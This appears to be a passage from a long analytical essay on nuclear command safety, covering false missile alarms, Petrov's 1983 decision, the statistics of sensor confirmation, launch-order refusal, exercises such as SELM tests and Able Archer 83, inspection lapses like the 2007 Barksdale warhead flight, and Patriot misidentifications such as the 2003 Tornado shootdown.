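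The alert continued despite the officers' disbelief. The two senators say the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But calling it set off other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off and stayed up for several hours. The crew of the president's airborne command post had acted separately. They taxied into position for take-off on the first notice of a possible attack, and a watch officer then told them to stay where they were, according to the fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser sent to the Pentagon (Brzezinski, 1980).

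On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. Strategic Air Command again told its crews to start their engines. According to *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the missile display conference ended four minutes after the first false display. Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. Its officers had good reason to suspect a repeat of the fault, yet they followed the same procedure as before.

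Engineers blamed an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. This fault does not explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the six that the Pentagon's display showed on 6 June. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

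NORAD changed the test message to remove the number of missiles, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. The command posts set up a permanent voice line. Strategic Air Command had previously told its duty officer to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors. It appears from Budura's notes that he also had to wait for either at least medium confidence from NORAD or direct sensor data.

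These changes left more time for thought but less time for bombers to escape a real attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. In 1985, GAO found that the improvements had not ended the problem.

During one of these alarms, Brzezinski's military assistant woke him with a phone call at three in the morning to report an attack, and later said it involved 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began in the early hours in Washington and 2,200 fits the chip's pattern of twos and zeros.

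Hart and Goldwater asked whether any checklist could cover every scenario, and whether officers were learning to balance checklists with judgement. In June 1980, officers recognised the fault but had no quick way to stop the procedures it had triggered. They needed a checklist step for declaring the display unreliable and better training in spotting faults.

### Petrov's decision

The most famous false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning satellite system showed missiles coming from the United States, eventually five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the system's command centre. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

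Petrov phoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. By his own account, he waited more than twenty minutes before he could be sure he was right. The Lowy Institute attributes the alarm to a rare alignment of the satellites with sunlight on high clouds. Engineers reportedly dealt with the fault by checking the reports against a satellite in a different orbit.

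This account relies mainly on Petrov's interviews, because no Soviet records comparable to the American memoranda are public. A semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July, perhaps by mistake, and adds that the defence minister spoke sternly to the system's chief designer.

The main dispute is whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as the popular version claims. Petrov reported to his superiors, and the computer had also sent its alarm up the chain automatically, although Orlando writes that he took no action. Orlando also writes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack, but at least three levels of command stood above his centre, and the Soviet Union organised its forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. On a warning alone, its leaders would probably have given at most a preliminary command to make the forces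 ready to strike back, and would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

Petrov could not know how his superiors would react, so his decision still took courage. It also spared them a false report at a dangerous time. But he was probably one of several safeguards, with at least one more after him.

One good decision is also weak evidence that judgement is reliable. The 3/*n* rule for faultless drills is too rough for so few cases. The exact upper limit on the failure rate after *n* successes, again with 95 per cent confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After one success that limit is 95 per cent, so the failure rate could be almost anything. Adding the American alarms of 9 November, 3 June and 6 June makes four successes and lowers the limit to about 53 per cent. Even that figure is optimistic, because the cases were not independent and a disastrous mistake might have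 left nobody to record it.

All four alarms were false, so an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right each time. We therefore cannot tell from these cases whether the same people would have recognised a real attack. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles could have misled him if someone had launched a small attack. He later put the odds that the alarm was false at about even. He also said his colleagues, who had purely military educations, would have reported an attack, in which case what was reported that night depended on who was on duty.

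### What a second sensor is worth

A simple calculation shows why officers should doubt a lone alarm even from a good sensor. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is one in a thousand per year, and a sensor would detect 99 per cent of attacks. It also gives one false alarm every two years. In an average year there are then 0.00099 real alarms (0.001 × 0.99) and 0.5 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

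0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.5) ≈ 0.2 per cent

The sensor detects nearly every attack, but attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by about 500 to one. If there were 78 false alarms a year, the number of conferences held about possible threats in 1979, only about one alarm in 79,000 would be real.

Now add a second sensor that would detect 95 per cent of attacks. When the first gives a false alarm, the second has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving one too. Both would correctly report an attack 0.00094 times a year (0.00099 × 0.95) and falsely report one 0.0005 times a year (0.5 × 0.001). The chance that a confirmed alarm is real is

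0.00094 ÷ (0.00094 + 0.0005) ≈ 65 per cent

If the second sensor should have detected the missiles by now but hasn't, the chance of a real attack drops to about one in 10,000.

The improvement depends on the two sensors failing independently. If a single computer fault can make both appear to report an attack, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the attack is real.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also affect the second through a shared fault | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
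|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.8% |
| All | 0.2% |

In 1979, agreement between several command posts was weak evidence of an attack because their screens showed data from the same source. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* makes the same point about staff reports, which may all repeat one invented event. An officer therefore needs to know where the data on each screen come from, including whether one computer program, with or without artificial intelligence, has processed all of them.

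The assumptions are illustrative, since nobody knows the true yearly chance of attack, and the results depend heavily on them. If a crisis raised that chance to one in a hundred, a lone alarm would be about 2 per cent likely to be real and a confirmed one about 95 per cent. Officers are right to take the political situation into account, but doing so makes a false alarm more convincing during a crisis, when the danger is greatest. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

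A low probability of attack can still justify an action that does little harm and can be reversed. Starting bomber engines when the probability is 0.2 per cent may be sensible, though a rival might notice and respond. Launching missiles at 65 per cent would mean starting a nuclear war by mistake about one time in three.

### Hering's question

A launch crew has none of this evidence, only a message whose codes it can check. In late 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer with about twenty years of service, was training as a missileer at Vandenberg. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. During the training, he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

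The Air Force removed Hering from the course. He said he was willing to carry out a lawful order but wanted to know what checks existed on the person giving it. The Air Force replied that a launch officer had no need to know. A board of inquiry recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he left the service in 1975.

The Air Force considered an officer who might hesitate unfit for a job in which missiles have to launch within minutes. But Hering had asked during training, the best time to find out that an officer has doubts. His discharge probably taught other students to keep similar questions to themselves. It also left his question unanswered, because a launch code can't show the state of mind of the president who gave the order.

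### What former commanders say about refusing

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons. Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told the senators that the military does not follow orders blindly. An order has to be legal. Among other things, the strike must be militarily necessary and proportionate and must distinguish military targets from civilians. He said that if he had doubts, he would have said that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. A senator asked what would happen next, and Kehler replied that he did not know exactly.

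Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, said at the same hearing that a president could replace a defence secretary or commander who resisted. Days later General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, said at a conference in Halifax, Canada, that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. He expected that the president would then ask what would be legal, and that the two of them would work out other options.

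Both generals described a conversation in which the president listens. Neither had faced such an order, so their statements are evidence only of what they intended to do. Some bad orders would also have been hard to call illegal, because military lawyers review the prepared strike options in advance and a president could choose a reviewed option for a terrible reason. The commander might then have to argue about whether the strike was necessary, with very little time if missiles were already on their way.

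### Should crews question more?

Some critics want launch crews to share this responsibility. Crews have a legal duty to refuse a clearly illegal order, but without training they are likely to fail to do so under pressure. They might also notice that an order makes no sense, for example if it arrives in a calm week with no earlier rise in alert level. Practice in asking for confirmation could help them catch a forged or mistaken message that has the right codes.

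The main argument against letting crews question launch orders is that underground crews cannot tell a justified order from an unjustified one. If they refuse both equally often, their doubts make the force less reliable but no better at telling the two apart. An enemy who expected many refusals might also be less afraid of retaliation. A crew that calls for an explanation during a real attack could lose its missiles before it gets an answer.

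Any two of a squadron's five crews can launch its missiles, so stopping a launch takes refusals from at least four. If each crew independently refused one order in five, they would block fewer than 1 per cent of launches. If each refused half the time, they would block only about 19 per cent. A few doubters therefore do little damage to deterrence, but they are unlikely to stop a reckless president. Refusals would be more likely to stop a launch if all the crews saw the same reason for doubt.

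The senior officers who speak to the president are better placed than launch crews to question an order. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that, when no attack is under way, the defence secretary should certify that a launch order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. Crews could then keep to checking codes, and instructors could give a better answer to students who ask Hering's question.

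## Exercises and inspections

Nuclear forces rehearse parts of the process that runs from a warning of attack to a missile in flight, but no rehearsal covers all of it.

| Rehearsal | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated launch | Launch commands, communications and missiles in their own silos | Ignition, flight and surprise |
| Unarmed test launch | Flight, accuracy and reliability | The missile's usual silo, a live warhead and surprise |
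| Command-post exercise | Messages and staff work at headquarters | Weapons and most of the people who handle them |
| Allied air exercise | Loading practice bombs and flying the mission | Real weapons and a real decision to release them |
| Large national drill | Moving forces and firing missiles on command | Commanders who do not know what is coming |
| Rehearsal with a political leader | The link between the leader and the forces | Real doubt about whether an attack is under way |

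### A simulated launch at Malmstrom

In September 2026 Air Force and Navy crews held a simulated launch at Malmstrom. The Air Force runs about two of these tests a year and calls them Simulated Electronic Launch-Minuteman. According to Eurasia Review's *Simulated Launch Tests Validate Land-Based U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (2026), this one was meant to check that an aircraft could launch the missiles if the underground launch centres were out of action.

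Planners schedule Simulated Electronic Launch Minuteman (SELM) tests up to five years ahead and choose one of the nine missile squadrons for each test (Waller, 2026, *625th STOS ensures nuclear readiness with SELM test*). Air Force Global Strike Command has estimated the work for one test at more than 1,500 hours over seven months.

The preparation follows a standard pattern. Schochenmaier and Lebens's *Team Minot validates deterrent capability* describes it from a test in North Dakota. The base takes two launch centres and six missiles off alert, and crews replace the operational panels in the launch centres with test panels. Maintainers then physically disconnect these sites, called a "mini-squadron", from the rest of the squadron so that no command sent within it can reach a missile still on alert. They also install test cabling and mechanical barriers. At Minot, a crisis team confirms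 that every site is safe, and quality inspectors make a final check of the equipment before anyone sends a command, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

At Malmstrom, the airborne launch crew then sent test commands to the isolated silos from a Navy E-6B Mercury aircraft. Engineers tracked how the equipment responded at each step. The sequence ends with the signal to ignite the missile's first stage, but the engine does not light.

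A successful test shows that commands from the aircraft reached the silos and that the equipment there carried them out in the right order. The test can also reveal a worn part or a bad software update before it causes trouble on alert. But the sample is small, because the Air Force has 400 Minuteman missiles, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force Test-Launches Unarmed Minuteman III ICBM* (2026), and two tests a year of six missiles each cover only 3 per cent of them. If all six missiles in a test work, the formula used above for false alarms puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 39 per cent. Ten such tests without a failure would lower the limit to about 5 per cent, provided the missiles are all alike.

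The Air Force publishes few details of its test results. After a test in Wyoming, the test manager said all six sites had "performed exactly as expected" (*F.E. Warren Tests Minuteman Reliability*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). A count of faults over many years would be more informative, but it could also be useful to an enemy.

The test is much weaker evidence about people. Major Quinn Sokolnicki, who commands the airborne unit's test flight, said that months of planning leave the crew "thoroughly prepared". At Minot, launch crews rehearsed the test procedures in the simulator beforehand. Everyone knows the date, the sequence and that no missile will leave its silo. A clean run therefore shows how well a rehearsed crew can perform, which may be better than an ordinary crew would perform on an ordinary night. The Air Force could measure the difference by choosing one crew at random on the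 day and comparing its mistakes with those of the rehearsed crew. The silos' isolation would protect against an error by either crew.

Few missileers will take part in a SELM test. A Malmstrom officer said in *Malmstrom airmen conduct SELM test* (Air Force Times, 2015) that the test came to the base about every six years. At two tests a year, each squadron is tested about every four and a half years, longer than the three years an officer now typically spends on alert. The airborne crews get more practice. They train every month and take part in one live launch a year, according to *625 STOS supports Giant Pace 25-1* (DVIDS).

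### Unarmed launches from California

The Air Force tests whether its missiles fly by launching them without nuclear warheads from Vandenberg. Airforce Technology's *US AFGSC tests unarmed Minuteman III ICBM from Vandenberg* (2026) reports that on 3 March 2026 operators from all three missile bases launched a Minuteman that carried two test re-entry vehicles to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Engineers collected data on the missile's accuracy and reliability. The Air Force launched another on 17 November and says it has completed more than 300 such tests. The Vanguard USA points out that the November announcement included no measured result.

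An unarmed launch covers the part that a simulated launch omits, but the missile leaves from a prepared site in California. Commanders therefore have to combine results from different missiles at different sites and assume that a missile that passed one test would have passed the other. Both tests could miss a fault that appears only when an engine ignites in an old operational silo.

The crews in these launches turn their keys and see the missile leave. They know that it is unarmed and that the Air Force chose the date long before, so the launch gives them confidence in the equipment but does not test how they would react to an unexpected order.

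### Headquarters, allies and leaders

In a command-post exercise, staffs exchange simulated reports and orders while few or no forces move. NATO held one called Steadfast Deterrence from 5 to 13 May 2026, with all 32 member states taking part. *Steadfast Deterrence 2026* (NATO Rapid Deployable Corps - Italy, 2026) describes it as computer-assisted. Such an exercise can show that a message went to the wrong headquarters or that nobody knew the next step, but not whether a ground crew would load the right weapon.

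NATO scheduled the 2026 edition of Steadfast Noon, its yearly nuclear exercise, for 13 to 23 October in Italy, with 17 countries and no live weapons. Colonel David Bull, who heads the alliance's nuclear operations, said the exercise ranged from simulated alerts to real flights (Teodoreanu, 2026, *NATO trimite un mesaj Moscovei*). Ground crews practise fuelling, loading and maintaining the aircraft. The scenario is secret, but military experts cited in Antena 3's *NATO începe manevrele nucleare anuale Steadfast Noon în Italia* (2026) believe that crews use practice bombs to rehearse moving weapons from underground stores to the aircraft. Some participants have no nuclear role of their own, such as Romania, which sent three F-16s with only conventional capabilities.

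The exercise is probably a good test of handling and flying. The hardest step in a real operation would be deciding to release American weapons to allied aircraft, and a crew can rehearse its own part without anyone practising that decision under pressure.

Russia's drills are larger and more public. Its three-day exercise with Belarus in May 2026 involved 64,000 troops, more than 200 missile launchers and 13 submarines, according to defence ministry figures in KSAT's *Russia holds nuclear drills on land, sea and air* (2026). Russian forces fired land-based, submarine, naval and air-launched missiles. The ministry said all of them hit their targets, but it may have left out any mistakes.

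Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told President Vladimir Putin that units in both countries had received nuclear munitions. According to Japan Today's *Russia flexes nuclear muscles as tensions rise with NATO*, Russian exercises usually use dummy warheads. Handing out real ones would give guards and handlers better practice, but it would also look much more like preparation for war, and foreign analysts might not be able to tell that it was an exercise.

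Putin followed the May drill in a video call with the Belarusian president, and in October 2025 Gerasimov reported to him by video during the annual strategic exercise, Grom. These calls test a communications link and show the public that the leader is in charge. They give him little practice in deciding, because he already knows nobody is attacking.

American presidents have rarely taken part in nuclear command exercises in person. In March 1982 Ronald Reagan watched the start of an exercise called Ivy League, but a former secretary of state, William Rogers, played the president. Using a stand-in lets the staff run the simulated war to its end without revealing how the real president would choose, but it also means that the one person entitled to order a nuclear strike gets the least practice. A president could rehearse privately with a few advisers, using incomplete and contradictory warnings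 and including the option to wait.

### Able Archer 83

Realistic exercises can alarm the country they are meant to deter. The most disputed case is Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in November 1983 in which NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet troops invaded West Germany and NATO responded with chemical and then nuclear weapons. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner two months before the exercise, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe.

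The exercise differed from earlier ones in at least four ways, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2013). A British intelligence report, quoted in a National Security Archive posting of November 2025, describes new message formats for the move from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had begun with forces already at general alert. This one first took them, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage of alert. That was better training for the staffs, but anyone listening in would have noticed an unfamiliar build-up. (The British report dates the exercise to 2–11 November. A letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) disputes those dates on the basis of an American after-action report, and most accounts now give 7–11 November.)

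American intercepts indicated that the Soviet 4th Air Army had gone on alert and was preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. He later became convinced that this had narrowly avoided a disaster, and said so in a memorandum when he retired in 1989. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board investigated, interviewed more than 75 people and concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" (National Security Archive, 2015).

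In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) rejects the idea that Able Archer was a near miss. He traces most of the evidence for Soviet panic to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Gordievsky recalled seeing urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November, but none of the documents he smuggled out links the exercise to fear of an attack. Project RYaN, the Soviet program that supposedly raised the alarm, was still being developed. Senior Soviet officials later said they had never heard of Able Archer, and in their memoirs they single out the downing of the Korean airliner as the dangerous moment of that year. Miles also observes that historians who use Warsaw Pact archives tend to find less alarm than those who rely on Western records.

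These arguments are strong against the claim that Soviet leaders considered striking first, but weaker against the evidence of an alert in Central Europe, because that evidence came from intercepts and not from Gordievsky. Even the CIA officers who answered Perroots accepted that Soviet air forces had been at an abnormally high state of alert. They added that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary American alert, with serious consequences. The most likely danger was therefore that each side would keep taking precautions in response to the other's, and one officer's sensible decision helped prevent this. American records are not enough to establish what Soviet leaders believed, and many Russian archives remain closed.

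### The Hawaii alert

Exercises can also mislead participants. On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates emergency alerts, published its investigation of the alert that April.

A night supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had decided to run an unannounced drill at the change of shift. The day supervisor knew about it but thought it was for the night staff only, so nobody was properly supervising the day shift when the drill began. The night supervisor phoned the warning officers, pretended to be calling from the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also contained the sentence "This is not a drill."

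Most of the officers realised that it was an exercise. The officer at the alert terminal said later that he had heard only the middle part and believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked yes when the software prompted him to confirm. The system did not require a second person to agree. The agency had no correction message ready and took 38 minutes to send one to people's phones.

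The confirmation box did not stop the alert because it guards against accidental clicks, and this officer meant to send the alert. A colleague who had heard the whole recording could have stopped him. The agency later required two people to send an alert and told supervisors to expect advance notice of drills. Hawaii's own investigation found that the officer had confused drills with real events before, so his managers also had an earlier chance to act.

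### Keeping a drill separate from reality

The simplest safeguard is to label every exercise message as an exercise. In Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert, the drill message had a label, but its text contradicted the label and one listener missed it. A label works better if it appears in every part of the message, if drills may not use the wording of real messages, and if the receiving system rejects any message with the label.

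Separate equipment offers better protection because it does not depend on anyone's attention. In the false alarm of 1979, test data reached live screens because NORAD was testing on a system connected to the real one. In the simulated launches at Malmstrom and Minot, by contrast, the crew may use real commands because only silos in the test configuration can receive them.

Neither measure helps a foreign government that can observe an exercise only from outside, so states also give advance notice. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, and in 1989 to give two weeks' notice of one major heavy bomber exercise each year. NATO announces Steadfast Noon publicly, and The Brussels Times' *NATO launches nuclear deterrence drill as tensions rise globally* (2026) reports NATO's assurance that the exercise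 is not directed against any country. The Air Force likewise said that it had scheduled its November test launch years earlier, according to Minot Daily News' *ICBM test launch verifies system reliability* (2026).

Announcing an exercise in advance does not always reassure the other side. Arms Control Association's *NATO, Russia Conduct Nuclear Exercises Amid Rising Tensions* reports that a Russian senator called the 2025 Steadfast Noon exercise "extremely dangerous", even though NATO had described it as routine. His complaint may have been political, since the exercise happens every October. But governments also use exercises to send messages, which gives the other side a reason to look for one. Colin Powell, then a military assistant at the Pentagon, warned in connection with a worldwide nuclear exercise planned for 1984 that a display of resolve could look like an intention to use the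 weapons.

A government can tell a rival the dates and general nature of an exercise and still surprise its own crews by not telling them which night a message will arrive.

Artificial intelligence can now write large amounts of convincing exercise material. In September 2026 NATO staff used an AI system to develop scripts for an exercise. A commentary in Eurasia Review warns that a summary or briefing based on such material could lose its exercise label and look like real intelligence. No public report describes this happening.

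The commentary recommends labelling fictional exercise material with labels that survive copying, summarising and translation into another country's system, so that a reader can always trace a claim to an invented event. Training software should use passwords and permissions that expire and cannot authorise real operations. Exercise directors should test these controls by trying to defeat them. For example, they could strip the label from a fictional report, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a live system, then record what the software blocked and what reached a person.

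These trials are a form of seeded error, a known fault planted to see whether anyone catches it. They are more convincing than a software instruction to treat everything as an exercise. They would take time away from the exercise, and strict controls could make it feel artificial. Most of these drawbacks are avoidable if the controls restrict only where the material can go and leave the scenario as difficult as before.

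### How American inspectors grade a unit

Exercises show whether a unit can do a task, while inspections also check whether it follows the rules while doing it. In the United States, each service inspects its own nuclear units, usually through the inspector general of the command that runs them. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency outside the services, carries out some inspections and observes the service's inspectors at others. A unit can expect a full inspection roughly every 18 to 24 months.

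Inspectors cannot watch everything, so they check a sample of a unit's work. They observe selected teams moving, loading or maintaining training weapons, examine tools and storage buildings, compare weapon records with the weapons in storage, and read some Personnel Reliability Program files. They also stage emergencies, such as an attempt to steal a weapon, to test the guards.

The overall grade is satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with a grade in between for a unit whose only serious faults lie with an outside organisation that supports it. One critical error can fail a whole unit. Malmstrom's missile wing failed in August 2013 because of mistakes in a security exercise, although the Air Force said it had done well in most areas. This strictness makes sense for nuclear weapons because good paperwork cannot make up for a lost warhead. It also means that either grade is a poor measure of the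 unit as a whole. Malmstrom's officers were sharing exam answers at the time, and the inspectors did not discover it.

Inspections miss lapses partly because inspectors see only a sample of a unit's work. If a unit skips a required check in one task out of 20, inspectors who watch ten tasks have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no lapses (0.95¹⁰). They would need to watch 59 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

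That calculation holds only if people behave as usual. A unit that knows the date can assign its best teams, rehearse the likely tasks and follow every step for a week. Inspectors would then find nothing wrong even in a thousand observations. Announced inspections therefore measure the best a unit can do. They are also easier to organise and give a commander a reason to correct neglected problems before the inspectors arrive.

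No-notice visits show how staff ordinarily behave, at least for the first few hours. But they disrupt real work, and armed guards need a reliable way to tell an inspector from an intruder. A good compromise would be to announce large readiness inspections and add many short, unannounced visits to watch routine jobs. Records and camera footage from before the visit would also help, because staff cannot change how they have already behaved.

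Little is public about how other states inspect their forces. Russia's defence ministry reported a comprehensive inspection of its Vladimir missile formation in October 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Rusya, Yars kıtalararası balistik füze sistemleriyle tatbikat yapıyor* describes mobile launchers dispersing, changing position and crossing simulated contaminated areas, while drones and helicopters searched for saboteurs. The commander of the missile forces led the accompanying staff exercise. Combining an inspection with an exercise lets inspectors see units on the move. The ministry's statement gave no grades.

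### Six warheads flown to Barksdale

The clearest American example of a habit that inspections missed came to light on 30 August 2007. A B-52 bomber had flown from Minot to Barksdale, a base in Louisiana, with twelve cruise missiles that the Air Force was retiring. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones, and for about 36 hours nobody knew that these had left storage.

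Air Force and Pentagon investigations reconstructed the sequence of errors. The missiles hung in two groups of six, each on a pylon that fits under one wing. Planners had replaced one of the pylons scheduled for the flight, but the storage crew worked from an outdated schedule. The crew was supposed to look through a small window in each missile to see which kind of warhead it held, but a transport team arrived early and towed the pylons away before that check was complete. The munitions control centre then failed to check the pylon against its records.

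The loaded bomber stood at Minot overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, because nobody thought it was carrying any. In the morning a member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under the right wing, which did have dummy warheads, and signed for all twelve. At Barksdale the aircraft stood for about another nine hours before a ground crew noticed that some of the missiles looked different.

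The checks at Minot were meant to be independent, but each team trusted the one before it. Crews had shipped many missiles on earlier flights without trouble, which made the checks seem pointless, and an informal schedule had replaced the official tracking process. Everyone believed the cargo was harmless, so they saw no reason to look closely. The ground crew at Barksdale may have found it easier to notice the nuclear warheads because they had not taken part in the preparation.

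Inspections had not revealed this habit, probably because of how they were designed. Teams under inspection knew that the inspectors would treat the item they were handling as a nuclear weapon, so they used the nuclear checklist. The flights to Barksdale were officially non-nuclear jobs, and the shortcut was in how crews decided that a job was non-nuclear. To find it, inspectors would have had to arrive unannounced on an ordinary working day and follow a supposedly non-nuclear missile from the store to the aircraft. A Pentagon task force under Larry Welch, the retired general who later praised the force's discipline, criticised the inspections as too limited.

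The Air Force removed several commanders and took dozens of people off nuclear duty. It banned crews from storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together and required signs on those without nuclear warheads. It also began to carry out more inspections with little or no notice. Separate storage is probably the most reliable of these changes, because a tired crew working from the wrong list can no longer pick up a nuclear warhead from the same building.

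### India's accidental launch

On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile without a warhead flew into Pakistan and crashed, killing nobody. India did not name the type, but analysts identified it as the BrahMos cruise missile, which is known mainly for its conventional role.

India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch two days later, calling it deeply regrettable and attributing it to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the missile had been released by accident during maintenance and inspection, and that the government was reviewing its procedures for both. In August the Indian Air Force said instead that a court of inquiry had found that three officers departed from standard procedures. The government dismissed them.

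Both explanations may be partly true, since a fault can turn a skipped step into a launch, but they call for different remedies. If three officers could send a missile into another country by departing from procedure, the equipment also lacked a barrier that would have stopped them. The American simulated launches guard against this by isolating the missiles and fitting mechanical barriers before anyone touches the controls. India has not published the inquiry's full findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether its crews had similar barriers and bypassed them.

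The agreement under which India and Pakistan warn each other of missile tests would not have helped, because it covers planned flights of ballistic missiles and this was an unplanned flight, apparently of a cruise missile. Pakistan's officers had to judge an unannounced object from its track alone, and India took two days to explain publicly what it was.

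## Supervising automated air defences

Crews of automated air defences judge objects from their tracks, as the Pakistani officers did with India's stray missile, but a computer has usually labelled each track as friendly or hostile before the crew looks at it. The crew's hardest task is to notice when the label is wrong. In four well-documented cases between 1988 and 2024, American crews mistook friendly or civilian aircraft for attackers and shot them down, killing 293 people in total.

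### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist who had worked on Army air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes for Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

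Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that identification has its own settings. An operator can decide what an object is from its position, speed and electronic emissions, and from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio signal to an aircraft and checks for a coded reply. The operator can also leave identification to the computer. In semi-automatic mode, an operator who does this is formally in the loop but approves targets based on labels the computer assigned.

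Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where its targets share the sky with friendly aircraft. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic rules "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

His main complaint is that the mode is almost all or nothing. Once the crew switches it on, the computer runs the sequence from classification to launch, and the operators have few ways to influence it. They can stop an engagement, but only if they spot a mistake very quickly, without having taken part in the decisions that led to it.

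When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that were too fast for an operator to handle step by step. Patriot's apparent success led the Army to trust automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, automatic mode was the default in official guidance.

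### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the accident. Ground staff had checked the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment before the flight, and the crew had checked the switches on the way home. But the equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.

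As the Tornado began its descent, the computer of an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a human approved the shot. Kahn and colleagues likewise write that in some of the 2003 incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a misidentified target.

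The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was likely to have would have been much narrower. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though a power failure might have prevented the aircraft from replying to that too. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could see little of the wider air picture.

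Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but mostly on generic threats and not on false alarms. The board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, so crews need practice in judging when they can safely wait.

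FlightGlobal also reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and belonged to a battery that had hit an Iraqi missile the day before. That success probably made them more willing to believe the next warning. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says three minutes passed between classification and destruction, so with a direct link the battery might have had time for a quick call to a headquarters with a fuller picture.

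*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's equipment. The British list is more useful for preventing another shootdown, because transponders eventually fail, and Patriot's broad criteria would have put the next aircraft with a broken one in the same danger.

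### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The system could then choose a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Returning a launcher to ready, previously a routine preparation, became the last step before a launch.

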